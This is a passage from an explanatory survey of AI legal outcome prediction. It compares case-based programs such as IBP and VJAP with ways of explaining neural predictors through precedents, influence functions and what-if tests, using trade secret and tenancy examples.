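- The defendant misappropriated it, either by obtaining it through improper means or by using it in breach of a confidential relationship.

*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, the documentation for an open-source version, describes how the program handles each issue:

1. It collects the factors in the new case that bear on the issue. If there are none, it uses a default answer that experts have set, or makes no prediction if there is no default.
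2. If all the factors favour one side, it predicts that this side wins the issue.
3. If the factors conflict, it looks for precedents that have all of them. If one side won all these precedents, it predicts that side.
4. If each side won some, it tries to explain away the defendant's wins. It can disregard a precedent that differs from the new case in a "knock-out" factor, meaning an especially important one. If it can disregard all the defendant's wins, it predicts the plaintiff. Otherwise it predicts the defendant.
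5. If no precedent has all the factors, it drops one of the plaintiff's factors at a time and searches again. It predicts the plaintiff only if every search favours the plaintiff, and otherwise makes no prediction.

The fifth step uses the same logic as precedential constraint. If plaintiffs have won without a helpful factor, a plaintiff who has that factor should win too. Finally, the program combines the issues. The plaintiff needs to win every issue joined by "and", but only one of those joined by "or".

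In the valve case, the nondisclosure agreement and the security measures both show efforts to keep the design secret, so the company wins that issue. The agreement (F4) also supports a confidential relationship, while the disclosure in negotiations (F1) counts against one. Only precedent A has both factors, and the plaintiff won it, so the company wins this issue too. Nothing in the case description suggests that the competitor did not use the design, so the company wins the issue of use by default.

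Whether the design has value is a harder issue, because the only relevant factor is that people could reverse-engineer it (F16). Step 2 would give this issue, and therefore the whole case, to the competitor, even though precedent A requires the opposite result. The original IBP avoids this mistake because it does not treat an issue as disputed if only weak factors bear on it, and *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) lists F16 as a weak factor. The company therefore wins the issue by default, and IBP predicts that it will win the case.

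### How accurate was IBP?

The original evaluation tested predictions for 184 trade secret cases, each based on the other 183. The table gives the share of all cases that each program predicted correctly, counting cases without a prediction as errors.

| Program | Correct | Cases without a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.8% | 1 |
| Version of CATO | 77% | 22 |
| Version of HYPO | 67.9% | 50 |

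The best of the machine-learning programs, which learned rules from the cases, was right in 88% of cases. HYPO was right in 93.3% of the cases for which it made a prediction, so its low score comes mostly from the cases for which it made none. Neither HYPO nor CATO was designed for prediction. Brüninghaus and Ashley report in *Predicting Outcomes of Case-Based Legal Arguments* that IBP's lead over all its competitors was statistically significant, and that both the model of issues and the precedents contributed to its accuracy.

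Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, later rebuilt IBP from the published descriptions and got a lower accuracy, 85.4% on 185 cases from the same collection. His result shows that the accuracy depends on easily overlooked details of the legal model. It does not prove the first figure wrong, because he could not tell exactly which factors the original program had assigned to which issues.

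In 64 of the 185 cases, all the factors favoured the same side, which made the outcome easy to predict. On the remaining 121, the rebuilt IBP was right 81% of the time. Without the step that explains away contrary precedents, its accuracy fell to 58.7%, slightly below the 61.2% from always predicting the plaintiff. That step uses knock-out factors that people had marked by hand, so much of IBP's success depended on knowing in advance which factors were powerful.

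Like most of the ECtHR scores, all these figures are based on facts that courts recorded when they already knew the result. Ashley and Brüninghaus acknowledge that their approach assumes judges write reasonably complete and candid opinions, including about the facts that favoured the losing side. Legal scholars disagree on whether judges do this.

### Weighing the purposes of the law

Lawyers also argue about what a rule is for. Suppose a park bans animals and a blind visitor arrives with a guide dog. Her lawyer could argue that a guide dog should not count as an "animal", because the ban would otherwise keep her from using the park on her own. Grabmair designed VJAP (the Value Judgment Argumentative Prediction system) to include such arguments.

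VJAP uses four values that trade secret law protects or has to respect: the plaintiff's interest in property, the plaintiff's interest in confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use information that is already available. Each factor affects one or more of these values. For instance, a unique product strengthens the plaintiff's property interest, while disclosure to outsiders weakens both the property and confidentiality interests.

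The VJAP program first builds a network of arguments. The top level is the claim that the defendant misappropriated a trade secret. The levels below it are, in order, the issues, arguments that the effects on one side outweigh those on the other, precedents in which a court made a similar trade-off, and arguments for and against each comparison with a precedent. VJAP then calculates the strength of the lowest arguments from numerical weights for the effects of the factors, and passes the results upwards. If its confidence in the top claim is above 0.5, it predicts that the plaintiff will win.

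VJAP learns the weights from decided cases. It starts with random weights and tries changes, mostly to one weight at a time, keeping a change if the new weights predict the training cases at least as well as the old ones. It sometimes accepts worse weights so that it does not get stuck with a set that no single change can improve.

Grabmair compared several versions of VJAP with other methods on the 121 cases that had factors for both sides. The first column of results comes from predicting each case using the other 120, and the second from dividing the cases into five groups and predicting each group using the other four.

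| Method | One case at a time | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the plaintiff | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Rebuilt IBP | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| VJAP with all available precedents | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| VJAP with earlier precedents only | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| VJAP without precedents | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| Total weight for each side, without arguments | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |

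Grabmair (2017), in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, calls VJAP's performance competitive with standard machine-learning methods such as naive Bayes and decision trees, which also used the factors but produced no legal arguments. That description is fair. With only 121 cases, a difference of five percentage points is about six cases, and he did not test the differences for statistical significance.

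VJAP's arguments did not clearly improve its predictions. Adding up the weights for each side worked about as well as the full version. The reason to use the arguments must therefore be what people can do with them. Including them may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all, at least when the factors are already known and the collection of cases is small.

### What a lawyer can examine

If IBP predicts that the company will win the valve case, the competitor's lawyer can check each part of the reasoning. She can ask whether her client signed the agreement, whether it covered the valve, and whether precedent A is still good law. She can also look for a relevant fact missing from the list of factors. If she finds a mistake, she can see which issue it affects and whether that issue was necessary for the plaintiff's win.

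Arguments for the losing side are particularly useful. If the program showed only precedent A, the company's lawyer would not know how the competitor might respond. She learns from precedent B that she should establish that the company never told outsiders about the design. HYPO could also generate hypothetical variations of a case to explore such weaknesses.

These arguments are also closely tied to the prediction. IBP's explanation reports the issues and precedents that produced its answer, so it is faithful to how the program reasoned from the factors, though the factors themselves may be wrong. VJAP's arguments also contribute to its prediction, but the weights determine how much each one counts. A lawyer can read the judgment to check whether a precedent involved a unique product, but she cannot use it to check whether that factor's weight should be 0.4 or 0.7.

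One of VJAP's texts shows how readable arguments can expose a mistake. In the *ILG Industries* case, the plaintiff told outsiders about its product but bound them to confidentiality. VJAP generated an argument that this was enough to establish secrecy because the product was unique and the plaintiff's property interest was therefore strong. It used *Allen* as support, a case the plaintiff won despite having no security measures. It also generated a sensible reply for the defendant, that the information in *Allen* had saved time or expense and the information in *ILG* had not.

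The next reply makes no sense. According to the generated text, the disclosure to outsiders strengthens the plaintiff's case in *ILG* because the plaintiff had waived its interests, but a waiver should weaken the case. A lawyer can spot this error without knowing anything about the software, and can then decide whether the rest of the argument still holds.

There is some evidence that programs can produce good legal arguments. Rissland and colleagues describe a blind test of GREBE, Karl Branting's program, which combines rules with precedents. An expert graded its analyses alongside those of law students, and the program compared favourably. But good arguments do not guarantee good predictions, and neither this test nor the experiment with CATO measured whether the arguments helped lawyers better decide which predictions to trust.

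### The cost of building a model

All these programs need experts to choose the factors, organise them into issues and describe the precedents. The trade secret collection grew from HYPO's 33 cases to CATO's 148 and then to more than 180 for IBP. In 2016, Grabmair knew of no other collection of its kind. A law firm that handles dozens of areas of law could hardly repeat this work for each one.

Automatic extraction can do some of the labelling, though its errors then enter the arguments. The number of precedents can be small because one close precedent can support an argument, whereas a neural network needs many examples to find a pattern. The open-source version of IBP comes with a demonstration database of only 28 cases. Its documentation reports accuracy similar to the original's 91%, but the program makes predictions for fewer cases.

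Case-based reasoning is most worth the effort for questions that arise often and depend on the same few facts. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* gives the example of whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Courts decide this frequently, the law is fairly settled, and the worker knows most of the relevant facts. A new question about blockchain contracts would be a poor choice because there are few precedents to compare.

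### Present, absent or somewhere in between

A factor is either present or absent, but the facts behind it may vary in strength. Showing a drawing to one supplier is different from handing it out at a trade fair. In *A. H. Emery v. Marcan Products*, the court accepted that a company could show drawings to a few outsiders for a particular purpose without necessarily losing its secret. Somebody has to decide how many disclosures are enough for the factor to apply, and that may be the point in dispute.

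Ignoring the strength of factors can also produce odd results when a program compares precedents. Bench-Capon and Atkinson imagine a plaintiff with a unique product that loses because it disclosed its secret to outsiders (F10). The next plaintiff also has a unique product but published its secret in a public forum (F27). Its case is clearly weaker, yet the precedent does not require it to lose, because F10 and F27 are different factors. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that whenever a strong factor applies, the program should also add the weaker factors of the same kind.

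HYPO's dimensions preserve more of these differences, although ten of the 13 had only two possible values. Prakken proposes a version of precedential constraint for dimensions that requires only knowing which side higher or lower values favour. Suppose a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of his income there. A court finds that he changed his tax residence and declares that 12 months would have been enough. The next taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 50% of his income there. A later court must reach the same result, because 24 months exceeds the required 12. In this version, it cannot use the lower percentage to distinguish the precedent, even though the first court may not have meant to make the share of income irrelevant.

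None of this determines how a court should balance factors that no precedent has compared. Prakken considers this a separate problem, because precedential constraint concerns only what earlier decisions have settled. That is a good answer for a theory of precedent, but a prediction program must still handle unsettled cases. IBP uses knock-out and weak factors, which are a rough solution, while VJAP uses weights, which allow finer distinctions but are harder to check.

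### When the law changes

Courts add new considerations over time. In *Carroll v. United States*, which introduced the rule that allows police to search a car without a warrant in some circumstances, the court did not discuss privacy. In *South Dakota v. Opperman*, it stressed that privacy must be considered. In *California v. Carney*, it later considered how to treat a vehicle that someone uses as a home. A program using a list of factors from the time of *Carroll* would have missed the main arguments in *Carney*. Adding the new factors to old cases is an imperfect solution, because the earlier judges never weighed them.

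Some decisions change the issues that later courts consider. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, in which the US Supreme Court set out a three-part test for whether a law violates the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. Later courts needed the test more than they needed to know how the court had balanced the facts. Experts have to change the structure of the model to represent such a decision.

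A neural predictor also goes out of date, as the falling accuracy on newer ECtHR cases suggested. A factor model has the advantage that experts can see what to change. They can remove an overruled precedent, add a factor or divide an issue in two, and examine which arguments the change affects. But someone has to notice that the law has changed and pay for the revision.

VJAP's good result with only earlier precedents is weak evidence that such programs can keep up with case law as new cases are decided. Each argument relied on cases decided at least a year before the one being predicted, as a lawyer's argument would have. But the program had learned its weights from all the other training cases, including later ones, so its predictions still drew on information that no lawyer could have had at the time.

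### Countries without binding precedent

Precedential constraint comes from common-law countries such as England and the United States, where courts are generally expected to follow relevant precedents. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, courts start from statutes and codes, and a single earlier decision usually has less formal authority. If a court may depart from precedent A, the company cannot claim that A requires the court to rule in its favor.

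Prakken replies that people in civil-law countries can also ask what a body of precedents implies for a legal problem, though perhaps in different ways. A German lawyer who wants to know how courts interpret a vague term in a statute will look at earlier decisions too. A program could present the result to her as consistent with past practice instead of legally required.

Case-based reasoning can also work alongside statutes. CABARET, which Rissland developed with David Skalak, dealt with US tax deductions for a home office. If a taxpayer met all but one of the conditions in a rule, the program could use precedents to build an argument that he had met the remaining condition or that it was not necessary. This is close to what lawyers do with a code, and it does not require each precedent to be binding.

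The reply is plausible, but the accuracy figures for IBP and VJAP all come from US trade secret disputes, so they don't measure how well the programs would predict decisions in a system where judges cite fewer precedents or give shorter reasons. In such a system, experts might have to take more of the issues and factors from statutes and commentaries, and the program would have fewer explicit comparisons to learn from.

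## Can precedents explain the output of a neural network?

IBP and VJAP predict outcomes by comparing cases, so the precedents in their explanations contributed to the prediction. A neural predictor also learns from decided cases, but training leaves only a set of weights, and the network does not look up precedents when given a new case. To explain a prediction with precedents, a program has to find them afterwards, work out which training cases influenced the weights, or make the prediction itself in place of the network.

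### Arguing for an answer that is already there

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) describes a program that finds the precedents after the prediction has been made. The program needs only the predictor's output, the training cases with their outcomes, and information on which side each feature of a case favours, so it does not look inside the predictor.

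The program looks for a training case with the same outcome as the prediction and as few relevant differences from the new case as possible. A difference is relevant if it makes the new case support the predicted outcome less strongly than the training case did. The program then simulates a dispute in which a proponent defends the output and an opponent attacks it.

Their example is a small trade secret dispute. The case names in the table come from Bench-Capon's *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021).

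| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Deception by the defendant, security measures | Disclosure to outsiders, information available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
| *NoMeasures* | Bribery of an employee | Disclosure to outsiders, information available elsewhere | Defendant |
| *Bribed* (new) | Bribery of an employee, security measures | Disclosure to outsiders, reverse-engineerable product | Plaintiff (predicted) |

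Neither precedent forces a result in *Bribed*. The proponent starts by citing *Deceived*, where the plaintiff had also taken security measures and won despite telling outsiders. The opponent has three possible attacks, and the proponent needs an answer to each:

- **No deception.** The opponent objects that nobody deceived the plaintiff in *Bribed*. The proponent answers that bribery takes the place of deception, because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret.
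- **Reverse engineering.** The opponent objects that people can reverse-engineer the product in *Bribed*, which was not so in *Deceived*. The proponent answers that the information in *Deceived* was available elsewhere, which comes to much the same thing.
- **A counterexample.** The opponent cites *NoMeasures*, which also involved bribery and disclosure to outsiders, and which the defendant won. The proponent answers that *Deceived* matches *Bribed* completely once the two replacements are made, so the counterexample loses its force.

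The opponent has no moves left, so the proponent wins. A lawyer can now see that agreeing with the prediction means accepting that bribery is as bad as deception and that easy reverse engineering hurts the plaintiff no more than availability elsewhere. Both are legal claims that she can check or dispute.

The basic program does not check whether one factor can replace or cancel another. Prakken and Ratsma leave it to experts to specify this, for example with CATO's hierarchy. The proponent may even reply that a difference doesn't matter, without pointing to anything that makes up for it. As a result, the proponent can win a dispute about any output as long as the training data contain a case with the same outcome and at least one shared factor favouring that outcome, so winning is no evidence that the output is correct.

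### Training cases that contradict one another

Prakken and Ratsma tested the program on three public datasets, none of them legal. The datasets cover mushrooms (edible or poisonous), customers of a telecom company (stayed or left), and applicants to a master's programme (admitted or refused). The researchers used each feature's correlation with the outcomes to determine which outcome it favours. They then treated each case in turn as the new case, with all the others as possible precedents.

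Two cases contradict each other if one received an outcome and the other, though at least as strong for that outcome, received the opposite one. For instance, one applicant was at least as good on every measure as a student who was admitted, but no better on any measure than a student who was refused. The precedents force both outcomes for this applicant, and the program can produce a justification for either.

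| | Mushrooms | Telecom customers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Cases that no other case contradicts | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Cases to remove to end all contradictions | 0.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Cases with a precedent that has no relevant differences | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Equally good precedents per case, on average | 82 | 77 | 106 |

Contradictions were more common with more data. In a random sample of 500 telecom customers, 84.2% of cases had no contradictions, because a smaller collection is less likely to contain an exception. Court decisions probably resemble the telecom data more than the mushroom data, because judges disagree, and even consistent decisions will look contradictory if the list of factors omits the fact that distinguishes them.

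Another problem is that a lawyer who sees one precedent cannot tell that the program could have picked any of a hundred others that are equally good. And in over 90% of cases the dispute ends almost immediately, because the precedent has no relevant differences that the opponent could use to distinguish it.

However, contradictions are useful as a warning. The best predictor for the telecom data had an F-score of 0.89 on the customers without contradictions and 0.72 on the others. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison to analyse data-driven systems, including COMPAS, a controversial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

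Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, changed the program so that it gives priority to precedents that the other cases support. Citing a precedent then means that similar cases usually end the same way, not that they always do. They also tried a version for users without access to the training data, which cites the predictor's own earlier outputs. That may be acceptable for telecom customers, but in law the cited precedents would be cases that no court had decided.

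### One issue at a time

The proponent in *Bribed* could also answer the missing deception by pointing out that the information was available elsewhere in the *Deceived* case but not in *Bribed*. *Bribed* then lacks both a strength and a weakness of *Deceived*, and the two differences might cancel out. But how the defendant behaved has nothing to do with where else people could find the information. Bench-Capon objects that the program lists all such replies and leaves the user to work out which ones make legal sense.

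His solution is to organise the explanation by issue, as IBP does with its predictions. Nobody disputes that the defendant in *Bribed* used improper means, so the explanation can leave out the whole exchange about bribery and deception. The remaining questions are whether the plaintiff kept the information secret although it told outsiders, and whether the information was valuable although people could reverse-engineer the product. The plaintiff's security measures settle the first question, as they did in *Deceived*. They also settle the second, because the court in *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* protected a recipe for a drink that competitors could easily copy.

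Bench-Capon sets this out as issue, rule, application and conclusion, a format that US law schools teach. He gives a full example from *Boeing v. Sierracin*. Sierracin made cockpit windows for Boeing, lost the contract, and went on making them from Boeing's drawings to sell as spare parts. The explanation begins with the two points that decided the case:

- Boeing had disclosed the drawings to outsiders, but only under restrictions. An earlier decision, *Trandes*, treated such restrictions as adequate protection.
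- Boeing had disclosed the drawings to Sierracin in negotiations, but Sierracin knew that they were confidential. *Laser Industries* had settled that this knowledge matters more.

A reader who doesn't see why the first point matters can ask "So?" and learn that Boeing had maintained secrecy, then ask again and learn that the drawings were a trade secret. Asking "Why?" leads in the other direction, towards the facts.

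Comparing cases issue by issue also requires far fewer precedents than comparing whole cases. No issue in Bench-Capon's model depends on more than five elements, so each has at most 32 combinations. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle every combination across all the issues. This assumes that every factor is clearly present or absent, which he admits is often untrue.

Bench-Capon infers from the outcome which replies succeeded. This makes sense for a judgment, where the court has already ruled, but less sense for a prediction, because the outcome is what the lawyer wants to check. Still, if the precedents settle every issue, they lead to a result independently of the network, and a lawyer would have good reason to distrust a network that predicted a different one.

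### A good precedent for a wrong prediction

The earlier tenant's 78% chance of success came from the name of the Harbour Street advice centre. Suppose she caused the leak herself and ought to lose. The network still predicts a win because of the centre's name. Given this prediction, Prakken and Ratsma's program looks for a tenant who won and finds one who reported a leak promptly. The opponent objects that the current tenant caused her leak, and the proponent replies that her prompt report makes up for it.

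The program chose the precedent to fit its prediction, so the precedent and the 78% don't confirm each other, though they appear to. Without the precedent, the lawyer might have doubted the 78%.

A precedent found after a prediction is most likely to mislead lawyers when the network relied on clues with no legal meaning, because they would see a respectable legal argument instead of the shortcut. One such clue is wording that reveals the outcome, which *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines for the UK Employment Tribunal.

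In the tests, the program often found a precedent with no relevant differences even when the prediction was wrong. Among the applicants, it found one for 95% of the correct predictions and 69% of the wrong ones. With the full telecom data, the figures were 97% and 94%. Such a precedent is therefore modest evidence that a prediction about an applicant is right, and almost no evidence that a prediction about a telecom customer is right.

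Peters and colleagues call the program's output a justification and write that "justifications do not explain the actual behaviour of the model".

### Tracing which cases influenced the network

The most direct way to find out whether a training case mattered is to remove it, train the network again and see whether the prediction changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, this would mean training the network more than 8,000 times. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, estimated the effect instead with influence functions, a method from statistics. If *z* is a training case and *z*′ the new case, then:

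influence(*z*, *z*′) = −∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here ℓ is the training penalty for giving the court's decision a low probability. The calculation has three steps:

1. ∇ℓ(*z*) records how the penalty for the training case changes with each weight of the network.
2. *H* describes how the penalty over all the training cases curves as the weights change. Multiplying by −*H*⁻¹ gives the shift in the weights that would follow if the training case counted slightly more.
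3. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(*z*′) turns this shift into a change in the penalty for the new case.

A negative score means that the training case pushed the network towards the court's decision in the new case.

Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with the precedents relevant to ECtHR judgments. A precedent is *applied* if the new case had the same outcome and *distinguished* if the new case had the opposite one. It is *positive* if the court had found a violation and *negative* if the complaint had failed. They defined relevant precedents both narrowly, as only the cases that the judges cited, and broadly, as all earlier cases in which applicants had invoked the same articles.

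The table shows how strongly the influence scores correlated with each type of precedent for two predictors based on LEGAL-BERT. The two-way predictor separates violations from everything else. The three-way predictor also separates failed complaints from articles that nobody invoked.

| Type of precedent | Two-way, cited | Two-way, same articles | Three-way, cited | Three-way, same articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
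| Applied, positive | 0.013 | 0.180 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Applied, negative | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| Distinguished, positive | −0.003 | −0.026 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Distinguished, negative | −0.002 | −0.023 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The highest correlation, 0.18, is for earlier violations of the same articles. It may reflect little more than similar subject matter, since cases about prison conditions share a vocabulary. The correlations for distinguished precedents are close to zero or negative, so the networks show no sign of being able to distinguish precedents, as lawyers must when a case resembles one they want to avoid. The three-way predictor was slightly more accurate than the two-way one, but its overall correlation with precedent was lower, at 0.085 compared with 0.157.

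The figures for cited cases look worse than they are. Judges cite so few cases that even a network whose most influential cases were exactly the cited ones would score below 0.1, by a rough calculation from the study's counts. The software also counted a cited case as distinguished if the outcomes differed, regardless of what the judges wrote about it. But 0.013 is low even compared with the score that ideal network would get.

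Valvoda and Cotterell tested whether the networks follow precedents that support their own predictions, which are sometimes wrong. When they sorted the precedents by the predicted outcome instead of the court's decision, the correlations fell to between 0.007 and 0.032, so these precedents do not explain the predictions.

These results are evidence against the idea that a network reasons like a judge, but they don't count against tracing influence. A list of influential cases may be faithful even if no lawyer would cite them. For the tenant, the list would probably consist of other claims that the Harbour Street centre prepared. If the lawyer noticed this connection, she would discover the fault in the prediction. But the connection would not be marked on the list, and she might notice only that the other tenants had won.

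Estimates of how training examples influence a network's output are uncertain. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), influence functions use only the finished network and miss how each example affected it during training. They also cannot separate the effects of general training from those of later training on a particular task, and legal predictors usually have both. *MAGIC* (2025) defines the aim as predicting how a model's output would change if its training data changed, which researchers can check.

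Medvedeva criticises the study for using facts written after the decision and for not explaining new predictions. The second criticism follows from the formula, which includes the penalty for the new case and so requires that case's outcome. For a pending case, a program would have to use the predicted outcome instead.

### Letting the cases decide

If the precedents themselves produce the prediction, they cannot be an afterthought. One way to do this is abstract argumentation, which treats every past case as an argument for its outcome and works out which arguments survive each other's attacks. Two rules determine the attacks:

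- A past case attacks another if it had the opposite outcome and has all the other's features plus at least one more. If several cases with the same outcome qualify, only those closest to the target attack it.
- The new case knocks out every past case that has a feature it lacks.

An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat all its attackers. The program starts with a default outcome for a case about which nothing is known, and predicts that outcome if the argument for it survives.

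*Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives a simple example. The default is acquittal, and the only precedent is a homicide that ended in a conviction. A new defendant has killed someone in self-defence. The homicide precedent attacks the default and nothing attacks the precedent, so the program predicts a conviction. Suppose the court acquits. When the next defendant pleads self-defence, this acquittal attacks the older conviction, the default survives, and the program predicts an acquittal.

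*Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) tested the approach on data about 6,172 US defendants, predicting whether each would reoffend within two years. It was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. On 2,000 simulated claims for a welfare benefit, the figures were 99.5% and 99.6%. For the defendants, the network of cases was about 91% smaller than the decision tree, which should make it easier to inspect.

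The researchers had to turn ages and numbers of earlier offences into yes-or-no features, such as "aged 21 or under". Many defendants then had identical features but different outcomes. The best solution was to merge defendants with identical features into a single case with the majority's outcome. This raised average accuracy across a range of settings from 49% to 64%. After merging, a "case" in the explanation may be a group of people, some of whom had the opposite outcome, and a lawyer cannot cite a group as a precedent.

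Prakken and Ratsma also object that the method does not record which side a feature favours. Suppose an earlier plaintiff won despite three weaknesses, and the new plaintiff has only two of them. A lawyer would cite that precedent, but the method discards it because the new case lacks one of the precedent's features.

Prakken and his colleagues have since turned their method into a predictor. *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) describes a version in which the program tries to defend both outcomes. To dismiss a difference, the proponent now has to name features on which the new case is stronger, and those features must matter clearly more than the ones on which it is weaker. If the program can defend only one outcome, it predicts that one. Otherwise it predicts the more common outcome. The table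 shows the better of two versions on most of the datasets, alongside a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

| Data | One outcome defensible | Both | Neither | Accuracy | Random forest | Always the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 86% | 12% | 2% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Telecom customers | 71% | 16% | 13% | 77% | 79% | 73% |
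| Terrorist incidents (suicide attack or not) | 76% | 12% | 12% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Reoffending | 14% | 86% | 0% | 67% | 66% | 66% |

The accuracy figures make the program look better than it is, because always choosing the more common outcome does nearly as well on three of the four datasets. The results on the reoffending data are the most discouraging. The program could make a case for either outcome for 86% of the people in that dataset, so most of its predictions came from the fallback rule rather than from precedents.

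Its explanations are not fully transparent either. Another machine-learning model estimated how much each feature matters, so a lawyer who asks why one feature outweighs another will get no legal answer. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, take this further with a model that learns the importance of features and the structure of the debate together, using the gradient methods that train neural networks.

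All these programs start from a table of features, whereas lawyers work from texts. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, assign a language model to each past case. The model reads the text, decides whether the case is relevant to the new one, and lists which of the new case's factors the past case contains. Abstract argumentation then determines the outcome. On invented credit card applications, this method worked better than giving a language model all the cases in a single prompt, but only when the new application had many factors. The debate is easy to follow, but it would still go wrong if a model misread a precedent.

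In *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights*, T.Y.S.S, Elganayni and colleagues (2024) give precedents to a neural network, which still makes the prediction. A retrieval model trained to find cases in which applicants had invoked similar articles selects the precedents, and the network learns to use them along with the facts. This improved predictions, especially for articles with few cases. The precedents contribute to the output here, but the network may use them in any way that lowers its training penalty, so the improvement does not show that the network compares cases as a lawyer would.

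### Presenting the precedent as an argument

The remaining option is to keep the precedent found after the prediction and label it honestly. A screen could display, "This is the best argument for the predicted outcome. The network did not use it." The lawyer would then judge the argument on its content, like a suggestion from a colleague. This approach works with any predictor, and it suits an advocate who has to argue for that outcome anyway.

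A warning label gives little protection to someone deciding whether to trust the prediction, because a convincing precedent is still convincing with the label attached. Neither Prakken and Ratsma nor Peters and colleagues have tested whether users keep the warning in mind.

A better safeguard is to argue for both outcomes every time. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) distinguishes precedents that match the predicted outcome from contrasting ones, and a program can show the closest precedent of each kind. The choice of precedents then doesn't depend on the network's prediction, so a strong argument for one outcome and a weak one for the other would be informative.

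The 2026 experiments offer some support for this. When Peters and colleagues looked only at cases in which their program could defend a single outcome, the random forest's accuracy rose from 66% to 71% on reoffending and from 79% to 82% on the telecom customers. With a simpler way of weighing features, accuracy on the telecom customers reached 94%, although only 19% of them met the condition. These were presumably the easier cases, but a lawyer would still like to know which ones they are.

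Of the three approaches, letting the cases decide gives the most trustworthy explanation, because a lawyer can trace a bad prediction to the bad precedent that produced it. It suits areas where experts have already listed the factors and the loss of accuracy is small. Tracing influence is more useful to developers looking for faults like the Harbour Street shortcut than to a lawyer with one client. For a network that reads raw text, arguing both sides is the most practical choice. The tenant's lawyer would then see the precedent about prompt reporting next to one in which a tenant had caused the damage and lost, and could ask why the network's confidence was so high.

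## What can be learned by changing the facts and asking again?

The tenant's lawyer can investigate the 78% herself, without access to the network's weights. If she deletes the name of the Harbour Street advice centre from the case description and runs the predictor again, the prediction falls to 45%.

Lawyers test legal rules by changing the facts of a case. If an advocate argues that a company gives up a trade secret by showing it to a competitor, a judge may ask whether that would still be true if the competitor had promised to keep the secret. If the advocate has to say no, the rule was too broad and the promise matters. HYPO imitated this practice by generating hypothetical variations of a dispute. A what-if test applies the same method to a predictor by changing one detail in a case description and checking whether the prediction changes as it should under the law.

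Such a test can take three forms:

- Change a fact that matters, and the prediction should move in a known direction. A tenant's chances should fall if she caused the leak herself.
- Change something that doesn't matter, and the prediction should stay the same. The colour of the stained carpet should make no difference.
- Change a fact step by step until the predicted outcome flips, and compare the turning point with the one in the law. If tenants have 14 days to report a leak, the flip should come between day 14 and day 15.

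*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests whether language models are fair as judges by changing irrelevant details in real cases. The researchers find the sentences that mention a detail, replace it, and submit each version of the case as a separate query so that the model cannot compare them.

### Variations on the valve case

Precedents can supply the expected answers. In the valve case, a nondisclosure agreement and security measures favour the company, while disclosure in negotiations and easy reverse engineering count against it. The plaintiff in precedent A had the same two weaknesses and only the agreement in its favour, but still won. The plaintiff in precedent B had only security measures in its favour, and lost after disclosing its secret in negotiations and to outsiders.

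| Change to the description | What the precedents require | What the predictor should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Company wins (A) | Predict the company |
| Same facts in different words | Company wins (A) | Give the same figure |
| Delete the security measures | Company wins (A) | Still predict the company, with the same or a lower figure |
| Add disclosure to outsiders | Nothing | Give the company the same or a lower figure |
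| Add disclosure to outsiders and delete the agreement | Competitor wins (B) | Predict the competitor |

Without the security measures, the company has exactly what the plaintiff had in precedent A, so it must still win. Its chances may fall, because security measures help a plaintiff, but the predicted winner should not change.

The lawyer has to be careful how she makes this change. Precedent A contains no factor about security measures, and CATO lists the absence of security measures as a separate factor that favours the defendant (F19). If she replaces the sentence with "The company took no security measures" instead of just deleting it, she gives the competitor an argument that the defendant in precedent A did not have, and precedent A no longer settles the case.

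Adding disclosure to outsiders also removes the constraint from precedent A, because the plaintiff there had made no such disclosure. Precedent B doesn't force a result either, because the plaintiff there had no nondisclosure agreement. Both sides now have an argument, so the lawyer can check only which way the figure moves. If she also deletes the agreement, the company is in a weaker position than the plaintiff that lost in precedent B, and the prediction should flip.

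Rewording the facts should not change the answer, even if the new text looks very different. The passages that Zhang and Ashley used to look for factors inside language models include several that describe the same factor, F19, but differ in industry, information and style. In one, a biotech company keeps its specifications "on a shared drive with no access controls". In another, which imitates a complaint about textile pricing, the plaintiff did not limit which employees could view the process.

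### What a failed test means

If rewording the same facts changes the prediction, the lawyer can treat the size of the change as a margin of error. If five versions give predictions between 70% and 82%, she can't attribute a five-point drop to a disclosure she added.

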